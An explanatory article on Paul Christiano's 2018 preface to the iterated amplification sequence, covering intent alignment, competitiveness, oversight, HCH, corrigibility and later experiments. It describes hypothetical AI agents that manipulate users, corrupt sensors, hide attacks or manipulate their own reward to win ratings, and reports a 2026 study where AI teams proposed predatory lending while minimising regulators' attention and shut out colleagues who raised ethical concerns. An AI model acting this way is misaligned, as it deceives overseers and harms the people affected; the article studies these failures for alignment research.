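# Paul Christiano's Preface to the Iterated Amplification Sequence

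## What the preface is and what problem it addresses

On 10 November 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, posted a short essay titled "Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification". It opens a series on iterated amplification, a proposed way of training AI systems. A person works with several copies of the current AI, and their joint answers are used to train a slightly more capable AI. The process then repeats with the new AI. In the preface, Christiano names the problem he is working on, lists the hopes that the method depends on, and says who the series is for.

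The preface appeared on LessWrong, a long-running discussion site, and on the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team had built as a hub for technical alignment research. The Forum had left beta twelve days earlier, on 29 October (Machine Intelligence Research Institute [MIRI], 2018). Only 50 to 100 researchers could post there, but all their posts also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment.

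The organisers also wanted the site to bring newcomers into the field, so they arranged for three introductory series, or sequences, to run at the same time. In *Alignment Newsletter #31*, Shah (2018) told subscribers to expect a post a day from one of the three. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote about embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they act on. Rohin Shah, of the academic research centre CHAI, compiled a sequence on value learning, which concerns whether a machine could work out what people value from how they behave. Christiano's sequence was the third. A visitor that month would have found three quite different accounts of what makes alignment difficult, sometimes within the same week.

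### Where a training signal comes from

Christiano writes about machine learning (ML) systems trained by gradient descent. These are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss L(θ) along every parameter. After enough steps the system does well by the chosen measure, but whether it does what the developers had in mind depends on how well the measure captures that.

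In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, an October 2018 OpenAI post for general readers, Christiano and Dario Amodei use "training signal" to mean the information a system gets about how well it is doing. In supervised learning, the signal is a correct label for each example. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Christiano and Amodei point out that ML theory mostly takes the signal as given, while in practice it has to come from somewhere.

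Where it can come from is the starting point of the technical paper behind that post. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by the source of their signal and give an example of each kind:

| | A program can supply the signal | A person can supply it | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
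| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The middle column covers much useful work. No formula defines good driving, but people can demonstrate it, or watch an AI drive and judge the result. A reward function can then learn to predict their judgments. Christiano led some of the early research on this kind of human feedback in 2017. The method works as long as the person can tell good output from bad.

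Suppose a city wants an AI to compare two designs for its transit system. The developers could train it to imitate human judgments, but those may be far from the best available. They could train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues write that people in this position tend to find a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want, such as user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

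Earlier in 2018, Christiano had considered the same worry for a much more powerful system. He imagined an AI that searches over long sequences of actions, predicts what its sensors would record after each one, and picks the sequence that human raters would score highest. The raters see only the predicted sensor readings. Controlling what reaches a sensor is often far easier than improving the world, so a strong enough search will find plans that look very good in the readings but aren't. Raters who could follow every step of a plan might notice the step that corrupts the sensor, but he expected the plans to become too complicated for that. He also saw a separate problem that better ratings alone would not fix. A great many networks could score well in training while encoding the wrong goals, and the difference would show only in new circumstances.

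### Alignment as trying

In the preface, Christiano describes the goal as an AI that is "actually trying to do what we want". This is a short form of a definition he published in April 2018, which says that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He still used this definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, under the more specific name "intent alignment".

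The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its competence. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant would still count as aligned if it misunderstood an instruction or failed to foresee a side effect. Suppose the assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant made a mistake while trying to do what H wants, so its behaviour is aligned in Christiano's sense. More knowledge would make it better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI can even make the catastrophic mistake of building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

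The definition also doesn't require a finished theory of human values. An argument by Stuart Armstrong, which Shah summarises in the neighbouring sequence, shows why Christiano might want to avoid needing one. It assumes we know a person's behaviour perfectly, as a policy π that gives their response to every situation. To recover the values behind π, we can treat the person as a planner p that turns a reward function R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. But many pairs of p and R fit π equally well. The person might plan perfectly, with R rewarding exactly what they do. R might be zero everywhere, with p producing π regardless. We could also flip the sign of R and pair it with a planner that flips it back. A machine that maximised R alone would behave very differently depending on which pair it had picked.

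Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI would itself be trying to learn what H prefers, so nobody has to extract R before building the system. The AI would also weigh whether the question of apples or oranges is worth an interruption. This mostly shifts the difficulty to the terms of the definition, which Christiano calls extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and one can't simply infer a system's motive from the objective that shaped it. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly aren't trying to maximise that. Christiano thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

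Commentators disagree about whether this is a good place to draw the line. Shah liked the split between motivation and competence because it puts the major, urgent difficulty into one subproblem. An AI that means well will still make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai agreed that the split was useful but doubted that it separates urgent problems from less urgent ones. A well-meaning AI could give people so much power so fast that their moral development can't keep up, or, while trying to help, give them philosophical arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Under Christiano's definition these are failures of competence, and Dai feared that people would therefore treat them as less important.

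Shah replied that a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values, and hold off on irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that realising this is the easy part, and that what counts as "high-impact" already depends on one's values. Christiano regretted having written that the excluded problems were much less urgent, since a definition shouldn't implicitly set priorities, but he still wanted a separate word for the problem he was working on. That seems reasonable, because the narrow definition marks out something a person can work on, although solving it would not by itself guarantee a good future. The definition is also relative to the operator, so an AI that faithfully serves a malicious person is aligned with that person.

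### Why ordinary machine learning, and why it has to compete

In the preface, Christiano aims iterated amplification at the particular alignment problem that would come with scaled-up versions of the ML systems of the day, and denies that it is a "silver bullet" for every problem with AI. On the sequence's page, *Iterated Amplification*, he describes that problem as "both narrower and broader than you might expect". It is narrower because of the definition above, and presumably broader because of the range of systems he wanted to cover, since he hoped for a method that would keep working as ML grew more powerful.

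Christiano had explained his reasons for this focus in November 2016, when he wrote about what he called "prosaic AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. A prosaic AGI would be built with known techniques and a great deal of computing power, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought that was ample reason to prepare for it. He also thought AGI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, and guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years than if it didn't.

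The obvious reply is to wait until such systems exist and study them then. Christiano had two answers. One was that alignment research wasn't short of the kind of detail that building the systems would reveal. Having one at hand might make researchers several times more efficient, but it wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution. The other was a bound on what ignorance costs. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown design choice, and the likeliest option has probability p. Someone who works on that option today has a chance p of doing useful work, so learning the answer in advance would multiply the expected value of the next hour by at most 1/p. With p at one quarter, that is a factor of four. Four is a lot to lose, but it hardly justifies doing nothing. (The bound covers the next hour of work by one person. A field that spreads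 itself over several options needs a different sum.)

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem is impossible, because the argument has to rule out every solution anyone might think of. He added that if aligning a prosaic AGI were infeasible, this would be extremely valuable to know, because the world would then have to rely on coordination to avoid building such systems.

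The preface's bet on ordinary ML has held up well. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a core assumption of the Google DeepMind researchers is that the current paradigm will remain the dominant route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. They conclude that they need an accurate signal for whether an AI's action is good or bad that still works when the AI is more capable than its human overseers. The preface described the same problem seven years earlier with its transit system example.

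Christiano's remaining requirement was competitiveness, meaning that an aligned AI should be about as capable and as cheap as an unaligned one. The central question of *The Steering Problem*, the post he scheduled directly after the preface, includes a version of this requirement. Given access to human-level cognitive abilities, can one write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities? A safe but much less useful program would not meet the standard.

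The standard is this demanding for economic reasons. Christiano asks readers to imagine companies run entirely by powerful RL systems that maximise profit. These companies might make cheaper widgets, but they might also influence government policy and extort or manipulate their rivals. People could agree to use only handicapped systems that they can control, but anyone who didn't fully comply would gain an advantage, and a small number of defectors might quickly overtake the honest majority. He thought the world would probably cope with this, but he was very unhappy with the level of risk. He therefore compared proposals with the best unaligned system he could describe, because the further an aligned system falls short of it, the more pressure everyone faces to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

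Not everyone in the field thinks a safe AI must be this competitive. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that MIRI is more willing than he is to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Someone who expects governments and companies to restrain themselves can accept a less competitive method. The requirement is also hard for Christiano's own approach to meet, since human judgment is expensive even before it is amplified. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the DeepMind researchers likewise expect their amplified signal to be expensive to obtain.

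### Whom the sequence is for

Christiano intended the sequence to convey the intuitions behind iterated amplification, define the method, and present some of the important open questions. Most of the posts had already appeared on his blog, ai-alignment.com, where the essay on prosaic AGI had been available for two years. He expected the sequence to be most useful to people who wanted a fairly detailed understanding and something "more structured than ai-alignment.com" to orient themselves by.

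Christiano hoped the sequence would give readers enough background to follow most public discussion of iterated amplification. He also thought the posts could build intuition about alignment in general, even for readers who never thought about amplification again.

Christiano says the sequence is easier to follow for readers who know some ML, statistics and online learning, and who are familiar with other work on alignment. Online learning is the branch of ML in which a system learns from data that arrives one item at a time, from a source that may change. It is relevant because what the learner has to model in iterated amplification keeps changing. As the AI improves, so do the answers that a person can produce with its help, so Christiano and colleagues have to keep updating their model of the person. Christiano says readers without this background can start anyway and skip whatever seems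 to depend on it.

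## The hopes behind iterated amplification and the argument built on them

The preface bases iterated amplification on three hopes. The first is that an overseer (the person or system whose judgments or answers supply the training signal) can safely provide an AI's objective if the overseer is smarter than the AI. The second is that an RL system can learn from very sparse feedback, which would make it practical to use an overseer that takes a lot of computing power to run. The third is that a team of aligned agents may be smarter than any of its members and still be aligned.

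Christiano uses induction to argue that these hopes could lead to something much smarter than a person, though none of them sounds like a way to build it. An inductive argument establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next.

The starting case is an aligned human. Under Christiano's definition this is close to trivial if the human is also the operator, since people mostly try to do what they themselves want. Early in training the AI is weaker than this person, H, who can oversee it alone. Later H needs help, and gets it from copies of the AI. Write X_n for the AI after n rounds, and Amplify^H(X_n) for H working with several copies of it. Suppose X_n is aligned. If the hope about teams holds, Amplify^H(X_n) is aligned too, and smarter than X_n. That leaves room for a successor in between:

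X_n < X_{n+1} < Amplify^H(X_n), in order of intelligence.

If the hope about overseers holds, it is safe to train X_{n+1} on the team's judgment, because the team is smarter than X_{n+1}. The hope about sparse feedback makes this training practical even though the team is slow. X_{n+1} is then aligned and replaces X_n. If all this works, Christiano writes, "a team of the smartest agents we've been able to train so far" is a suitable overseer at every point in training. He calls the step that builds the stronger, slower team amplification, and the step that trains a single fast AI from it distillation.

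The consequences depend on which hope fails. If teams turn out no smarter than their members, they can't oversee a successor smarter than those members, and progress stalls, which would be disappointing but fairly safe. A team that is smarter but no longer aligned is worse, because training continues and the successor learns from bad judgments. If a smarter overseer's judgment isn't a safe objective, even a perfectly aligned team can produce a misaligned successor. And if training needs dense feedback, the method might be sound but too expensive for anyone to use.

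Christiano liked this structure because it splits one hard problem into two that look easier. He still expected at least one of them, amplification or distillation, to contain almost all of the difficulty.

Small errors are also a problem. In an earlier version of the argument, Christiano warned that the probability of error may grow exponentially over the rounds. Suppose an agent gives a harmful answer to one question in a million, a team consults ten copies of it, and a single harmful answer spoils the team's result. The team then fails about ten times in a million. If the successor imitates the team faithfully, failures included, the next team fails about a hundred times in a million, and after five rounds the agent fails on one question in ten. A team that catches its members' mistakes would do much better. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a similar but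 more recent and optimistic inductive argument. It also depends on a hope that the first AIs people defer to will improve their own alignment and wisdom, so that they only have to start out good enough and errors shrink from one generation to the next.

### One round of training

The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues turns the induction into a procedure in which the agent X answers questions. To answer a question Q, H first picks a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and X answers it with A₁. H then picks another, perhaps based on A₁, and they continue until X has answered a fixed number k of subquestions. Finally, H gives an answer A to the original question. The resulting transcript is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).

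No person could do this millions of times, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict H's decisions from the transcripts. H′ only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning to solve whole tasks. The system then runs Amplify^{H′}(X), with H′ in place of H, and collects question-answer pairs. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. All four processes (collecting transcripts, training H′, generating pairs, training X) run in parallel.

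At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns the answers to those too. Each time X improves, H can use its help to answer harder questions, which gives X better answers to learn from.

One of the paper's test problems is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each number in a set to another, and the question is where a number ends up after many applications. Take this one on five numbers:

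1 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 2, 2 → 5, 5 → 1.

To find where 1 ends up after thirteen applications, H splits thirteen into six, six and one instead of following every arrow. H asks X where 1 goes after six applications, and X returns 3. H asks where 3 goes after six more, and X returns 4. H looks up the last arrow, from 4 to 2, and answers 2. X could handle six applications because it had already learned from a team that split six into three and three. After training on the new answer and many like it, X can do thirteen in a single step, and H can use it to work out twenty-six.

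Without distillation, each helper would need helpers of its own. With ten helpers per question, six levels of helpers would require a million calls at the lowest level. (An idealised version of such a tree, with people at every node, is called HCH.) Distillation replaces the tree with one model, so the next team again needs only a handful of calls. The model doesn't have to solve the problem the way the team did. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, since splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be a very inefficient way to solve it.

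Unlike permutation problems, most of the questions Christiano cares about don't have right answers. To compare the two transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Someone then has to decide how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth, and no outside measure settles that. The goal is defined only by how H chooses the subquestions and weighs the answers, and Christiano and colleagues want X to learn these value judgments along with the skill.

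They argue that this kind of teamwork is easier than running a human organisation. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X still has something to learn from even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They also expect no trouble with incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences, because every copy is trained only to solve the problem in front of it.

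### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems: applying a permutation many times, evaluating a chain of variable definitions, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and finding which labelled tree a point belongs to. The largest instances had 64 elements. A hard-coded program took the place of the human, H, because, as OpenAI explained at the time, using a person would have introduced complications.

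X was compared with a model trained on the correct answers. X itself saw correct answers only for elementary lookups, such as a single arrow of the permutation. It still learned all five tasks, needing at most modestly more training steps than the other model.

Amplification needed far less expert effort than supervised learning, but about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification consulted the decomposing program between 6,000 times (variable definitions) and 24,000 times (shortest path). That is roughly a thousandfold difference, though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more consultations. The computation doubled because generating the data took about as much as learning from it. Producing one answer required between three and ten calls to X and H′, but each answer was used for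 about ten training steps.

A milder version of the compounding error also appeared. X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier subquestions, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. On these tasks, the losses in accuracy stayed small enough for X to keep learning. The decomposing program could also guard against errors by returning a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

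Christiano and colleagues acknowledged several simplifications in their experiments. They chose problems with computable answers so that they could check the results, and did not test whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks or whether a model could learn messy human decompositions. The range of training questions already covered every subquestion that would come up, but in practice a designer would have to arrange that. They also trained X to imitate the team's answers, but suspected that many important applications would instead require learning a reward function from the team and training X to maximise it.

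So the experiments support the claim that a team can remain more capable than its members, at least where someone already knows a good way to divide the work. They provide little evidence about alignment, because computing powers of a permutation gives a model no opportunity to act against anyone's wishes. The other two hopes are harder to defend after the switch from imitation to reward, because X is then searching for whatever scores well.

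### Whether a smarter overseer is enough

The entry *Informed oversight* on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment problems, gives a reason to doubt that a smart overseer could keep a weaker agent honest. In its example, a strong agent B, with a utility function U, oversees a weak agent A. When A produces an output y, B gives it a reward B(y), B's estimate of U(y). If A can't predict where the estimate is too high or too low, then maximising the reward is the same as maximising U from A's point of view. But A may well be able to predict these errors, even when B is much smarter, because A knows things about y that B doesn't.

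Christiano's original example was plagiarism. An agent asked for an original picture might lightly alter an obscure one. The agent knows where the picture came from, but an overseer with far better judgment about art may still have no way to find out, short of comparing it with every other picture. He later used a higher-stakes example, an agent that defends a computer system. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network, but a sequence of bits that looks harmless may cause a great deal of trouble.

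A commenter suggested the obvious fix of giving a low rating to any action whose rationale the overseer can't follow. The agent would be no better than its overseer at first, but amplification would later make the overseer more capable. Christiano answered that some actions work out well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that this sort of regularity may be important to how people act intelligently. An agent trained under the commenter's rule could never use it, because by the time the overseer understood one such action, the agent would have found subtler ones. A competing agent trained only on results would not have this limitation.

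If the overseer relaxes the rule and rewards whatever seems to have turned out well, the AI can be rewarded for deception. Someone who wants protection from attacks would reward it whenever no attack *appears* to have happened, so it would get the same reward for hiding an attack as for stopping one. Christiano concluded that amplification needs an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, which is a good deal stronger than the preface's "smarter". A team made of copies of a slightly weaker agent doesn't obviously meet that condition. The team might meet it if it could inspect the agent's internal computations as well as its outputs, but that would require tools for understanding neural networks that nobody had in 2018.

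### Paying for the overseer

The commenter who suggested the low ratings also asked why it doesn't ruin competitiveness if the overseer costs more to run than everyone else's reward function. Christiano replied that the higher cost is fine if and only if the number of evaluations is small enough. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the agent has to evaluate the agent less than a tenth as often as the agent acts.

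Suppose each action by the agent uses 1 unit of resources and each judgment by the overseer uses 10. If the overseer judges a fraction f of the actions, the average per action is 1 + 10f units.

| Share of actions judged | Cost per action |
|---|---|
| All | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 |

At one in ten, the overseer uses as many resources as the agent, which is the limit Christiano set. The last row is realistic, because in the 2017 work on human feedback that he led, people taught an agent complex behaviour by judging about 0.1% of its interactions with Atari games and simulated robots. At that rate, even an overseer that needs a thousand times the agent's resources would only double the total. Christiano also thought that a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up RL altogether, depending on how well RL works.

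Between judgments, though, the agent needs something else to learn from, usually a model that predicts what the overseer would say and takes fewer resources to consult. The commenter worried about this reliance on a model. An agent that has to model a complicated overseer can test fewer candidate actions than one with a simple reward function, and its tests are less accurate. A good judgment about a transit system is also much harder to model than a simulated robot's backflip.

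Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) consider "fuzzy" domains, where experts can judge a language model's outputs well but can judge only a few of them. They collect feedback in ordinary language during training and repeatedly optimise the model against proxy rewards. Goodhart's law applies to any such proxy, so the fewer outputs the experts judge, the more the result depends on how well the proxy matches their judgment on the rest.

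### Whether teams of aligned models stay aligned

In 2018 nobody could test the hope about teams on models with anything like a trained sense of right and wrong. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested it on such models from 2025. They gave 12 tasks to a single model and to a team of its copies. In ten of the tasks, the copies acted as managers, specialists and interns at a consultancy, who emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Each of these ten tasks drew on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, copies acting as a project manager and several coders built software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

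With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single models on the business goal and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, a grading model scored ethics using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. In one task, a regional bank wanted higher profits from consumer lending. On scales from 0 to 1, the single model scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Shen and colleagues describe both proposals in their blog post. The single model declined to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and included a compliance plan to minimise regulators' attention.

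Part of the difference came from single models refusing the job, which earns a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap on the original seven-point scale fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single models.

Judging from the transcripts, there seem to be two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering the whole task, so constraints not written into the subtask tended to get lost. When some agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. This is quite close to the office politics that Christiano and colleagues had expected copies of an AI to avoid.

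These teams differ from those in Christiano's argument. In his, a person at the top chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, at least until H′ takes over, and the copies never talk to each other, so they can't shut each other out. Shen and colleagues also didn't train a successor on the teams' output. Their measure of alignment differs from Christiano's, which is whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. A bank that wants profit arguably got more of what it wanted from the team.

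The problem with narrow subtasks applies more directly here, because amplification works by decomposing tasks. If H asks one copy about construction costs and another about capacity, neither has any reason to mention the neighbourhood that loses its only bus. H can ask about that separately, and the sample decomposition in the 2018 paper does include a search for risks. But H has to think of the question, and later H′ has to have learned to think of it.

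The size of the gap also depends heavily on the model. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent, most of the gap closed:

| Ethics score of teams minus single models | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
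|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the preface, Christiano only hopes that a team *may* stay aligned, and the first two rows suggest that it can come close. But the induction requires every team in the chain to stay aligned. On the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the gap between working alone and working in a team stayed the same. If a similar loss recurred in every round of amplification, each successor would learn from an overseer slightly worse than the agents that made it up.

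## How the sequence is arranged and how to read it

The preface introduces 22 further posts, which Christiano grouped into five parts. Each part takes up a question that the earlier ones leave open.

| Part | Question | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem statement | What problem does the method address? | The Steering Problem; Clarifying "AI Alignment"; An unaligned benchmark; Prosaic AI alignment |
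| 2. Basic intuition | Why might it work? | Approval-directed agents; Approval-directed bootstrapping; Humans Consulting HCH; Corrigibility |
| 3. The scheme | What is the method? | Iterated Distillation and Amplification; Benign model-free RL; Factored Cognition; Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts; AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification |
| 4. What needs doing | Which pieces are missing? | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment; The reward engineering problem; Capability amplification; Learning with catastrophes |
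| 5. Possible approaches | How might someone supply them? | Thoughts on reward engineering; Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance; Reliability amplification; Security amplification; Meta-execution |

Christiano posted 20 of these himself. Ajeya Cotra wrote "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", and "Factored Cognition" is the transcript of a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that studied how to break reasoning into small steps. Christiano planned to release a post every two or three days on average and did so through November 2018. The gaps then grew to about five days, and the last post was scheduled for 8 February 2019.

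### The problem and a benchmark

In "The Steering Problem", Christiano imagines asking a capable AI to run an academic conference. Writing down what makes a conference good would take far too long. An AI that imitates successful organisers can't do better than they do. An AI could instead maximise the organisers' reported satisfaction, but a thorough evaluation takes a lot of resources, and a superficial one produces a superficially good conference. It is much easier to hand the job to a person who cares how it turns out. Christiano therefore uses such a person, whom he names Hugh, as the standard. A program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if any project that relies on Hugh could switch to the program without much extra time, expense or side effects. He adds that a lack of computing power can't be the whole difficulty, because even a machine that could run any algorithm in a single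 step wouldn't obviously solve the problem.

"An unaligned benchmark" describes the planning system from earlier, whose human raters see its proposed actions and the sensor readings it predicts. Christiano considers having the raters judge either whether the outcome is good or whether people stay in control of the AI. He thinks nobody can reliably judge how good a whole future world is by seeing it through a screen. If the raters check for control instead, they can at best tell whether people *appear* to have it. To find out more, they could look ahead to when people try to use that control and see whether they get what they want, but then they would again have to judge whether the outcome is good.

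He ends the post by saying that a safe version would require training that removes bad behaviour even in rare cases, amplification good enough to supervise the system, and a workable notion of "bad behaviour". Most of the remaining posts address one of these requirements.

### Approval, HCH and corrigibility

Christiano describes the second part as considerably more informal, but writes that its intuitions "may be more important than the scheme itself". That makes sense if one expects the training algorithms to change, since a replacement could still be based on the same intuitions.

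The part opens with an alternative to giving an AI a goal. An approval-directed agent, Arthur, estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

a* = argmax_a E[r_Hugh(a)].

A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake so that nobody changes the goal. An approval-directed agent should fail more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, and Hugh can notice and fix the problem.

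Hugh still has to choose the ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 0.995 for waiting, 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but this is now lower than the rating for waiting, so Arthur waits.

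The drawback of approval-direction is that Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh. When playing chess, Arthur would pass over a brilliant move that Hugh mistakes for a blunder. To address this, Christiano proposes starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both together, with each overseer approving the step to a better one. Iterated amplification grew out of this idea.

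HCH describes where such improvements might lead. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the same machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

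One commenter asked how the recursion ends, since a Hugh who only passes each question along would create an infinite chain of copies that do no work. Another answered that Hugh can reply directly when he knows the answer and otherwise split the question into simpler ones. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem might ask for three lemmas, and the copies who receive them might ask for smaller lemmas, until someone can write down a proof. A third commenter pointed out that the definition of HCH may have several solutions. If some answer brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it, a machine that always gives that answer also fits the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when chains of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

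Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano also defined versions that use real learning algorithms. One trains a model to predict what a person would answer after consulting that same model. Another trains an RL system to maximise the evaluation given by a person who can consult that same system. His intuition was that the RL version could probably be as capable as the underlying algorithm, but the prediction version probably couldn't. In both, a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

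The other idea Christiano needs is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Many writers use the word more narrowly, for behaviours such as respecting an off switch. An approval-directed agent would have the properties Christiano describes whenever its overseer wants them. For example, it would turn off when someone presses the button because its overseer prefers that. Christiano thinks an agent could learn to be corrigible without an accurate model of human values, because people's wish not to be lied to by their AI is fairly easy to predict.

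He also argues that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would like the idea to become more accurate, so when it helps build a successor, it tries to reduce the error. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". He compares the AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. In amplification, a team's values could therefore drift a little in each round, and the team would try to correct the drift as long as it stayed corrigible. The inductive argument would then not require perfect alignment at every step.

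This is probably the most important claim in the second part, and it is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned that an AI that seems corrigible while it is weaker than humans might behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is smarter. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons rather than be a principle it reconsiders. A later critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, contrasts his account with an original version of corrigibility that has no basin of attraction. That version gives engineers a chance to keep improving the AI's other properties, but corrigibility doesn't improve itself. Christiano also conceded that an AI that learns corrigibility could still fail on unfamiliar inputs, so corrigibility can't be the protection against such failures.

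### The scheme

The first four posts of part three describe variants of the same method, and Christiano advises readers to pick whichever they find clearest and skim the others. They include the 2018 paper in which Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on toy problems. He singles out "Benign model-free RL" as the general outline. Model-free RL learns which actions to take without using a model of the world to plan ahead, and a benign agent is one that acts in accordance with its users' preferences. The outline has two steps:

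- Reward learning and robustness turn a slow, benign overseer into a fast, benign agent. Reward learning builds a reward function from the overseer's judgments, and robustness keeps the agent benign in situations that it didn't meet in training.
- Amplification turns the fast agent into a slower and more capable overseer, for example by letting a person consult it thousands of times in an hour.

Any algorithm that does one of these jobs can be used for the corresponding step, and alternating the two steps gives the method. Christiano's estimate of the overhead includes the slowdown from reward learning and robustness as well as the overseer's computation. He would have been happy with 10% for the slowdown and another 10% for an overseer that uses a thousand times as much computation per run as the agent but runs only once for every 10,000 times the agent does.

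For practical use, Christiano prefers to train a single agent on a reward it also helps define, because training a long series of separate agents would take more resources. This creates a new danger that the agent might manipulate the reward so that it rewards further manipulation. To prevent this, the person can sometimes work without the agent's help or consult an older copy of it.

When Christiano first published the post in March 2017, he thought there was a chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents. His largest technical doubt was whether anyone could achieve enough robustness. The outline doesn't cover systems that do a lot of planning, such as the one in "An unaligned benchmark", and he expected trouble with those too.

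Stuhlmüller's talk is about whether people can decompose problems. In Ought's set-up, a person gets a question and perhaps 15 minutes. They can write notes, reply, or ask subquestions, which go to other people who know nothing about the rest of the problem. Since nobody can paste a whole book into a question, participants pass pointers to longer material and open only the parts they need.

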